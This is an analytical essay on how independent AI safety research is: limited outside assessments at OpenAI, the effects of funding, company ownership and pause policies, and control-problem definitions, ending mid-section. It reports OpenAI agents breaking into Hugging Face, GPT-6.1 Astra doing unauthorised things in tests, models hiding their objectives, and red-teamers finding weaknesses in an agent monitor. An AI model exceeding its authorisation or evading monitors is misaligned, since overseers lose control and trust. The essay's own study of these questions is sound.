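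METR's first OpenAI assessment will cover a single training run, the company's largest using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR had said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. The magazine's owner is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' announcements support much of the article's criticism. According to Mowshowitz, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

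Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved.

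OpenAI has legitimate reasons to protect private messages and unreleased models, but these don't explain all of its restrictions. Anthropic has similar secrets and competitors, and it gave METR broader access a month earlier. OpenAI may have been more cautious because it was admitting four organisations at once, or because it wanted more control over what they published. Its follow-up with Transluce, planned for early 2027, will be a useful test, since OpenAI has said it intends to provide broader access then.

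Outsiders have continued to find problems. In October, according to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, after trying for three weeks to defeat it. Better access won't solve every problem with testing, however. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results apply outside the settings tested.

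### Ten papers without an outside check

Published safety research may also lack independent checks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Four were about human feedback, three about testing models for dangerous behaviour, two about interpretability and one about robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (a deliberate attempt to make a system fail) of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some detail.

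Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate. Navaie gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 27.8 per cent for the share of alignment papers that cite such a check. When none of the n papers in a sample cites one, his method gives an upper limit of 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84), so finding none in 30 papers would lower the limit to about 11 per cent. The interval accounts for chance in which papers were sampled but not for mistakes in classifying them, and Navaie classified them all himself. He is working on a study of at least 30 papers, with a second person checking his judgements.

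The measure also has a problem that a larger sample won't fix. A new paper can rarely cite a replication of its main result, because other researchers usually haven't seen the result yet. A field could replicate every important finding within a year and still score close to zero. A more informative measure would be the number of independent teams that try to reproduce each paper's main result in the few years after publication.

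The pilot doesn't compare companies with universities either, so it can't show whether commercial secrecy is to blame. Academics may avoid replications because journals and hiring committees prefer new results. A follow-up could separate these explanations by comparing company papers with public models and data to company papers on similar topics without them. If outsiders checked the first group much more often, lack of access would probably be part of the reason.

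## Who pays researchers outside the companies, and what that changes

Researchers outside AI companies can check the companies' work or study what it leaves out, but their funding comes from technology companies, charities and governments, all of which prefer some questions to others.

### How grants change a field

A funder can change a field just by choosing whom to fund, an effect called industrial selection. The effect grows as the funded researchers train others. Suppose 50 researchers study how to make chatbots more reliable and 50 study whether a very capable system would obey people. A company funds the first group. Each funded researcher trains two students who continue the same work, and each unfunded researcher trains one. In the next generation, 100 of the 150 researchers work on reliability. In the generation after that, 200 of 250 do, so reliability's share has grown from half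 to four fifths.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a similar case in heart medicine. Drug companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The funding helped many of these scientists, who may have been honest throughout, become leaders in their field. A large trial later found that two of the drugs increased deaths among people who had survived heart attacks.

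The tobacco industry selectively funded research on a large scale. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes the industry's research council, which boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, funded research on whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer but refused any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous.

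Food companies have also funded more research on some causes of disease than on others. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study of projects sponsored by the food industry, of which 40 per cent concerned lack of exercise and only 10 per cent highly processed food. Lack of exercise does harm people, so all the projects on it could have been accurate and useful. Early grants may also lead to later ones. *The ‘snowball effect’* examines this among people who took money from the alcohol industry at the start of their careers, and notes that little research has been done on how scientists decide whether to seek such funding.

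Funders can also try to change what a study concludes. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* describes how the tobacco industry tried to produce and present results on second-hand smoke that would support its lobbying. Outsiders can trace those efforts only because millions of pages of internal documents became public.

A researcher's earlier work can help distinguish selection from pressure. If she already held the funder's view, the funder probably selected her for it. If her conclusions changed only after the grant arrived, pressure is more likely, though new evidence may have persuaded her. The two problems also need different remedies, because repeating a study can expose a result distorted by pressure but can't answer a question that nobody had the money to study.

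### How large the effect is in medicine and nutrition

The best evidence comes from medicine. In 2017, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, although Cochrane rated that evidence as low-quality.

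Reviews of nutrition research suggest larger effects. Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, examined 17 reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020), in *Correction*, fixed a misprint in their own study of reviews on artificially sweetened drinks. The table compares these results with those from two sets of clinical trials, one from *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* and the other from *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of infant-formula research.

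| Conclusion that suits the industry | More industry involvement | Less or none | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugary drinks: no clear link with weight gain | 5 of 6 | 2 of 12 | 5.0 |
| Artificially sweetened drinks: favourable | 18 of 22 | 1 of 9 | 7.4 |
| Most-cited trials: sponsor's treatment favoured | 279 of 303 | 85 of 106 | 1.15 |
| Infant-formula trials: positive | 32 of 40 | 7 of 11 | 1.26 |

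The two large ratios are very uncertain because they come from few reviews. The confidence interval for sugary drinks runs from 1.3 to 19, and the one for artificial sweeteners from 1.2 to 47. The third row compares trials funded only by industry with trials that had mixed funding, so every trial in it had some industry money.

The infant-formula review is a weak counterexample. It found no statistically significant link between funding and conclusions, but its ratio is almost the same as Cochrane's, and 11 independent trials are too few to detect an effect of that size. A better counterexample is a study cited by *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research*, which found only 3.2 per cent more positive findings in industry-funded nutrition research.

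The effect may be larger in reviews than in trials because a reviewer has to judge which studies to include and how much to trust them. Most of the sugary-drink reviews with industry ties concluded that the evidence was insufficient, which is easier to defend than a claim that the drinks are harmless. According to three of the four industry-funded reviews, the company played no part in assessing the studies or interpreting the results. If that is true, the companies may simply have chosen reviewers who were already sceptical.

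Cochrane's standard checks for flawed methods did not explain the difference either. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. The choice of comparison may explain part of the difference. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, a different dose of the same drug, or another of the company's own drugs. A drug can do well in an honestly run trial of that kind and still be worse than a competitor's drug.

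### How far the comparison applies to AI safety

AI companies, like drug and tobacco companies, fund research that could lead governments to restrict their products. They can also choose which questions to fund, as easily as a food company can fund studies of exercise instead of processed food. The evidence that funders influence which questions get studied therefore probably applies to AI safety better than the evidence that they distort results.

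However, a tobacco company could only lose from research on cigarettes and cancer, whereas an AI company needs some of its safety research to work. Results that favour an AI company are also harder to identify. A paper showing that a model can deceive people might embarrass its developer, advertise the model's abilities or help the developer win a rule that burdens rivals.

Some AI findings are also easier to check than the results of drug trials. Another laboratory can test a training method on a public model within weeks, while a drug trial may take years. Other laboratories can't run these tests when the model is secret.

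The evidence about motives is also much weaker for AI. Lawsuits exposed what tobacco companies intended, but Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they can't prove technology companies are trying to influence academics. They also admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly because it provokes distaste, and that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

For these reasons, we can't apply Cochrane's figure of 1.27 to AI safety. An equivalent study would collect safety tests of many models and compare how often testers found serious dangers when the developer paid them and when it did not.

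### What studies of AI funding have found

Abdalla and Abdalla looked for ties between technology companies and 267 computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They could establish the funding of only 149, of whom 77 (52 per cent) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point. Because the funding of the other 118 is unknown, the share of all 267 could be anywhere from 29 to 73 per cent.

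Of the 33 researchers with known funding who had published on AI ethics, 19 (58 per cent) had received company money. The share was the same among all AI researchers (48 of 83), so there is no sign that companies particularly sought out ethicists. When past jobs, internships and student funding were also counted, 32 of the 33 had ties to companies, but a single internship many years earlier was enough to count as a tie.

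These numbers show how many academics a company might have influenced, but not whether it did, because Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded researchers wrote. Their data stop in April 2020, before companies sold chatbots to the public, and cover ethics and fairness rather than safety as a whole.

A larger study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, December 2025), analysed 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, mainly those published between 2018 and 2022. It identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022.

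Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. Selection would produce this gap, since funded researchers should become more prominent. But companies may also fund people who are already successful, or provide computing power and software that make their papers more useful to others.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of unfunded papers. These percentages aren't comparable, because the threshold for "highly cited" came from each group's own h5-index, the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each. An industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to qualify, while a paper with other funding needed 893. Gnewuch and Ruas also treat a correlation of 0.133 between funding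 and citations as explaining 13.3 per cent of the variation. For an ordinary correlation, the share explained is the square of the correlation, which here is less than 2 per cent.

The claim of insularity in the study's title is even weaker. Industry-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than the average across funding types, but the other two groups favoured papers from their own group even more. Industry-funded papers also cited only slightly newer work, which was 4.8 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for unfunded papers. None of these results separates safety research from other work on AI.

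Counts based on acknowledgements probably miss some funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's support, although the company's research blog names more than a thousand people who received funding or fellowships from it. Some of those people may never have published the work, so the gap does not show exactly how much funding went undisclosed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues attribute missing disclosures mainly to loose disclosure norms rather than deliberate secrecy.

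The interviews that Bo and colleagues published in August 2026 deal more directly with AI safety. Several of their 17 interviewees questioned whether company research was rigorous and neutral. A manager at a nonprofit said that companies have a business incentive to make their models look extremely robust, and that people trust the results because they assume the companies have the best scientists. Another interviewee said that people in AI safety are prejudiced against universities and doubt that they produce much good research.

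Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, and the interviews were about research with human subjects, so they can't show how common these views are. Researchers may also fail to notice what influences them. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* makes this criticism of earlier surveys, which had conflicting results on whether commercial ties have skewed university research.

### Charities with few donors

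A charity has no product to sell, but it also chooses which researchers to fund. A donor who believes that AI could kill everyone will tend to fund people who agree. As those people publish and train students, their view becomes more common in the field, so its popularity is poor evidence that it is right.

A few donors provide much of the charitable money for AI safety. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Losing one donor can disrupt a field that depends on so few. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the staff of its charitable Future Fund resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

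Some of these donors also have close ties to the companies their grantees study. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity, joined OpenAI's board. The charity disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, and he has since joined Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and another major donor to AI safety.

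A donor with shares in an AI company has a financial reason to prefer research that leaves its business intact. Such ties don't prove that any grant was a mistake, since someone who fears AI might reasonably invest in a company that seems careful and also pay for outside research. But this conflict of interest may grow, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If much of that goes to AI safety, researchers who criticise Anthropic may depend on money whose value rises with its share price.

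Personal connections can influence charitable funding of AI ethics too. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a report in The Intercept that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, received advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund.

Critics cited by Bo and colleagues argue that AI safety's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have made researchers in the field think too much alike. One interviewee said that at a conference for both safety and ethics researchers, the safety groups had "money and presence". If that is right, charitable funding also influences the direction of research, by favouring work on catastrophic risks over work on everyday harms. That may be the right choice, since companies have weak incentives to study catastrophes, but donors' belief in it doesn't show that it is.

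### Governments and universities

Governments don't need to sell a model, but they decide what their institutes study. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mandate that included strengthening American competitiveness. Both governments want a successful AI industry, so an institute that recommended a halt to development would be opposing the policy of the government that funds it.

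Both institutes have also relied on companies to voluntarily let them test unreleased models, so their officials, like METR's investigators, have a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

Political pressure can also reach universities. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, write that recent events in the United States show how a government can use research funding to enforce ideological compliance. A professor whose laboratory depends entirely on one government agency may be no freer than one who depends on a company.

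Universities also lack the computing power to study many questions themselves. According to Chesterman and Loy, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI in 2021, and Google spent that much on DeepMind alone. Public computing programmes such as the American NAIRR pilot and Britain's Isambard-AI may narrow the gap. Until they do, some academics will choose questions they can answer with small or older models, whoever pays their salaries.

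Grants and academic careers can also influence which problems researchers work on. A three-year grant suits a problem that will produce papers within two years better than it suits the mathematics of the control problem, which might produce nothing for five. One student interviewed by Bo and colleagues had an adviser who wanted to improve benchmark scores and build AGI. The student planned to fit the questions that seemed important into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. On average, though, the survey's respondents rated career and publication pressures as minor barriers to studying people.

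Universities lose many of their researchers to companies. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study which found that 25 per cent of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. The figure covers all AI research, so the rate for safety researchers could be quite different.

Moving to a company may speed up a researcher's safety work if it gives her better models and more chips. But she may then need approval to publish, and the university loses an independent critic and a teacher. Students who hope to work at a frontier company also have a reason to choose thesis topics that interest it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that scientists also return from industry to universities after years of privileged access to data, and that researchers with industry ties often become editors and reviewers who help decide what their field publishes.

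### What outside money makes possible

Defenders of charity and government funding reply that it pays for research companies neglect, and several programmes support that claim. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that began in 2021 with $15 million, funds research on how AI systems behave towards one another and towards people. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on multi-agent safety in their count. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. This is a form of safety by design, a topic on which the companies in that count rarely published.

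Because companies do so little of this work, outside money is less likely to replace spending they would have made anyway. But funding does not guarantee results, and multi-agent safety was also rare in the conference papers that Silva and Oduro classified. Charities and governments have made it possible to study some neglected questions, but they have not yet attracted many researchers to them.

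Outside funders also leave gaps. Bo and colleagues criticise two grant programmes, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for mainly seeking technical work, which they say discourages people who want to study how AI affects its users. One interviewee who reviews grants saw encouraging signs that funders were becoming more open to such studies. Another worked for a nonprofit that pays for student fellowships at universities, where ethics committees can oversee research on people.

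The Alignment Project also shows how hard it is to separate company money from public money. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and public bodies. Its topics include computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Company funding is a small concern there, because other mathematicians can check a proof regardless of who paid for it. It would matter much more if the same coalition paid for a judgement on whether Anthropic's models were safe.

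## Whether ownership and company rules protect safety work

Outside researchers can criticise a frontier company, but only the people who own or run it can postpone a model or keep a safety team going. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose unusual ownership structures so that profit alone would not settle such decisions. Some people in the AI safety field argue that no ownership structure can achieve this for long. Training a frontier model costs so much that a company has to raise money from investors and chip suppliers, who expect a return and can refuse to provide more. They conclude that a company that puts its mission ahead of profit will run short of money and fall behind.

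### Whether only profit-seekers can stay at the frontier

The claim about cost is hard to dispute. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), almost $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months, which is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. No charity could pay such bills, but a large government could, and so could a rich parent company, as Google does for Google DeepMind.

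Studying models slightly behind the best ones may cost much less than training new ones. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so a nonprofit could study nearly current models without training its own. It couldn't decide when the next one is released, though.

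Investors expect a return, but they don't always insist on control. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors paid $83 a share even though they cannot outvote the founders, and the shares opened at $111.50. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and investors might be less patient after a bad year.

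Investors can also influence a company without having votes. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply it with chips and resell its models. If Google disliked a long pause, it could offer the next batch of chips on worse terms.

The weakest step in the argument is from needing money to maximising profit. A company only has to earn enough to keep investors and suppliers willing to work with it, and Anthropic has enough cash to give up some revenue. A mission may also weaken for reasons other than profit, such as leaders coming to believe that a careful company does more good by staying ahead than by stopping. That belief also suits their investors, so it is hard to tell whether the belief or the financial interest came first.

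### OpenAI's nonprofit and its investors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, with a cap on their returns, and the nonprofit's board kept control. In November 2023 that board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, and within five days Altman was chief executive again. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, so they had a financial motive as well as loyalty to him. The board had full legal authority to fire Altman but could not keep him out, because it could not replace the staff. It never gave safety as its reason, so the case does not clearly show investors defeating a safety decision.

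In 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI that could shrink to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had proposed that its nonprofit give up control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the caps on investors' returns and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. A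 safety committee of the foundation's board can also stop a model's release.

These are strong powers on paper, but at the time of the restructuring nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board. The foundation also has a financial interest in avoiding a long delay, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares and a delay could reduce what it has to give away.

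### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to offer shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over that balance, so a member of the public harmed by Claude could not sue on those grounds. The duty therefore does more to allow directors to put safety ahead of profit than to force them to.

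| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
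| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They elect four of the seven directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. The founders' votes determine the other three seats. A majority of the founders decides how their single Class F share votes, so four people can control it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If every other voter opposed them, they would still win by 50.1 per cent to 49.9. Anthropic kept this structure in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing.

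A column in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), objects that ordinary shareholders have to trust seven people to do the right thing for humanity. Anthropic replies in the filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The arrangement protects safety work well if an investor wants to cut it, but much less if the founders do, because, as Mowshowitz notes, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

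If the trustees wanted to stop a training run that the founders favoured, they could elect directors who would order a halt, but they would need the employees to support them or at least stay neutral. Many employees own ordinary shares and could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading. Some would fear for their savings if a halt lowered the share price, while others joined Anthropic because they feared what AI might do. Nobody knows how many would take each side.

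The trustees might not want such a fight anyway. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names the trust's chair as Neil "Buddy" Shah, a leader in global health. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Once most of the founders have left, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer couldn't quickly replace the whole board. That would protect the company's independence, but the directors could still choose to neglect safety.

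### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Statements in a share-offering document are better evidence than those in a blog post because false statements in the document can lead to lawsuits. But companies also list remote dangers in these documents so that investors can't later say they weren't warned. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report, counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's.

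Anthropic uses safety as a selling point. In their letter to investors, the founders say they set up the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The cover page presents the unusual ownership structure as part of the company's commitment to safety. This emphasis on safety may attract customers who want a careful supplier, and it probably attracts researchers.

Anthropic also warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that accept fewer limits, and that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of the previous quarter's revenue, so a late model could hurt sales within months.

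Anthropic has already lost business by keeping to some of its principles. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay purchases. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up revenue for a principle, though it concerned how customers use AI, not how fast Anthropic develops it.

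Anthropic's most serious warnings to investors are about the technology itself. It says that advanced AI could pose existential risks to humanity and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also says that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that misbehaviour by those models could undermine the work. It warns that it may become less able to measure models' alignment because they have become better at concealing their objectives. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

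Hsu's criticism is fair, but the warnings also help Anthropic's managers. An investor who bought shares after reading that safety might delay a product has a weaker case against such a delay. How the managers use that freedom depends partly on the company's safety policy.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to use as its models become more capable. From 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

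Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the newest models. It also thought that one company could not provide some of the safeguards alone, such as protection against theft by the most capable governments. This second reason has some force, because a promise nobody can keep provides little protection. But before making the promise, Anthropic was better able to foresee this problem than anyone who relied on it.

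Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar clause, which allows the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

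Such clauses can fail even when every company would like to slow down. Suppose three companies each promise to pause if they are more than six months ahead, and the leader is three months ahead. None of them has to pause, even if all three think their next models are dangerous. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the condition for a pause will seldom be met. OpenAI's clause carries a different danger, because one careless company could give a second a reason to relax, and the second could then do the same for a third.

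A promise to pause if named rivals also paused would work better, provided each company could check on the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, restraint lasts longer when the firms can see each other's newest AI models.

Anthropic delayed a training run on its own, although Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that it would not slow down alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Amodei said the company wanted better protection against model theft and better alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay.

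Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. He wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as the second part of his September call for a slowdown.

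Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The company also decides which work counts as safety and is exempt from the 14-day rule. It kept releasing products, including new versions of two models ten days before the share listing. The delay was probably real, because Anthropic had told investors in October that it had put off training a frontier model for more than a month. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the essay came out, but an index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

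A six-week delay could use up much of a company's lead if a rival is three months behind. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei said this probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead. These decisions are evidence against the claim that a frontier company has to take every opportunity for profit. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes. A written promise is only a little firmer, since Anthropic dropped its own in February, though it had to change a published policy to do so.

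On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If Anthropic meant that literally, it could restore the old commitment to its policy.

Amodei defends staying at the frontier as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and makes rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that it could set an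 example from second place. Recruitment could plausibly spread practices that are easy to adopt, but a rival is less likely to copy a six-month pause in order to hire a few more engineers.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had sometimes done things it was not authorised to do.

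OpenAI's decision to hold back the update fits well with a concern about legal liability. Its agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July. If OpenAI had sold an agent that it knew might exceed its instructions, and the agent had then broken into another company's network, the internal tests would have helped the victim in court. The decision also fits a concern about reputation, because a bank that cannot trust an agent to stay within limits will not want it on its computers. OpenAI also still had a flagship product without the update, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale.

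Fear of regulation probably mattered too. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the July attack, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies. But OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules earlier in September. It may have feared the rules Congress would write after another accident more than regulation in general.

Conviction is the hardest motive to judge. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September even though it rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in its framework. Its leaders may have believed that safeguards could stop customers from misusing that ability but could not make a disobedient model obey. That month OpenAI also paused other training and some internal use of its most capable models, which was more than it needed to do to protect customers. But OpenAI's internal agents had caused the trouble that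 summer, so the company had a legal reason to restrain them as well.

Liability and reputation therefore explain the shelving best, though conviction may have contributed. A more revealing case would be a model that followed instructions in every test but gave researchers some reason to think it was hiding its aims. Customers would be happy with that model, and a lawyer might see little risk in selling it, so if OpenAI shelved it anyway, conviction would be a much better explanation. A halt ordered by the foundation's safety committee would also be stronger evidence that the ownership structure works than one chosen by managers.

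### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The agreement's main advantage is that six rivals accepted the same commitments at once, so none of them has to fear that an audit will burden it alone. An auditor could also tell each company whether its rivals were keeping their promises, if the companies allowed the findings to become public. The agreement probably changes least at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had safety committees and had promised to admit outside evaluators.

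The accord doesn't remove the reason Anthropic gave for weakening its policy, because it doesn't commit the companies to pause together when a model is too dangerous. Mowshowitz lists complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, including one about Anthropic's comment after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place." A company that believes this will accept an auditor more readily than a delay that lets a rival overtake it.

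## What it would mean for the control problem to be unsolvable

Delaying a dangerous model does the most good if researchers use the time to learn how to control it. Some people argue that researchers never will, because the control problem has no solution. But "unsolvable" has at least four meanings, and a proof that the problem is unsolvable in one sense can be weak evidence that it is unsolvable in another.

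### Four meanings of "unsolvable"

| Claim | What it means | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| No general test | No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program is safe | A procedure that always finishes and is never wrong |
| No full guarantee | Nobody can be certain that an advanced system will never cause serious harm | A proof that covers the system, its hardware and everything it might meet |
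| No method in time | Nobody will have a working way to control a system far more capable than people before someone builds one | A method that works and that the builders use |
| No controllable system | People could not keep any system that capable within limits, whatever its design | One such system that stays within its limits |

If no controllable system can exist, nobody will find a method in time and nobody can offer a full guarantee. But the lack of a general test doesn't mean that no controllable system can exist.

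A lift can be controllable even though no method can correctly judge every lift program someone might write. No such method can exist because a programmer could hide a hard mathematical puzzle in a program and make the doors open between floors if the program ever solved it. But a simple program for a lift with 20 floors, two door positions and three motor settings has only 120 possible states, so an engineer can check each one and confirm that the doors never open between floors.

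An advanced AI system would be far harder to check than a lift. Checking it might even be impossible, but that would be because of the particular system, not because nobody can test every program.

### Yampolskiy's case

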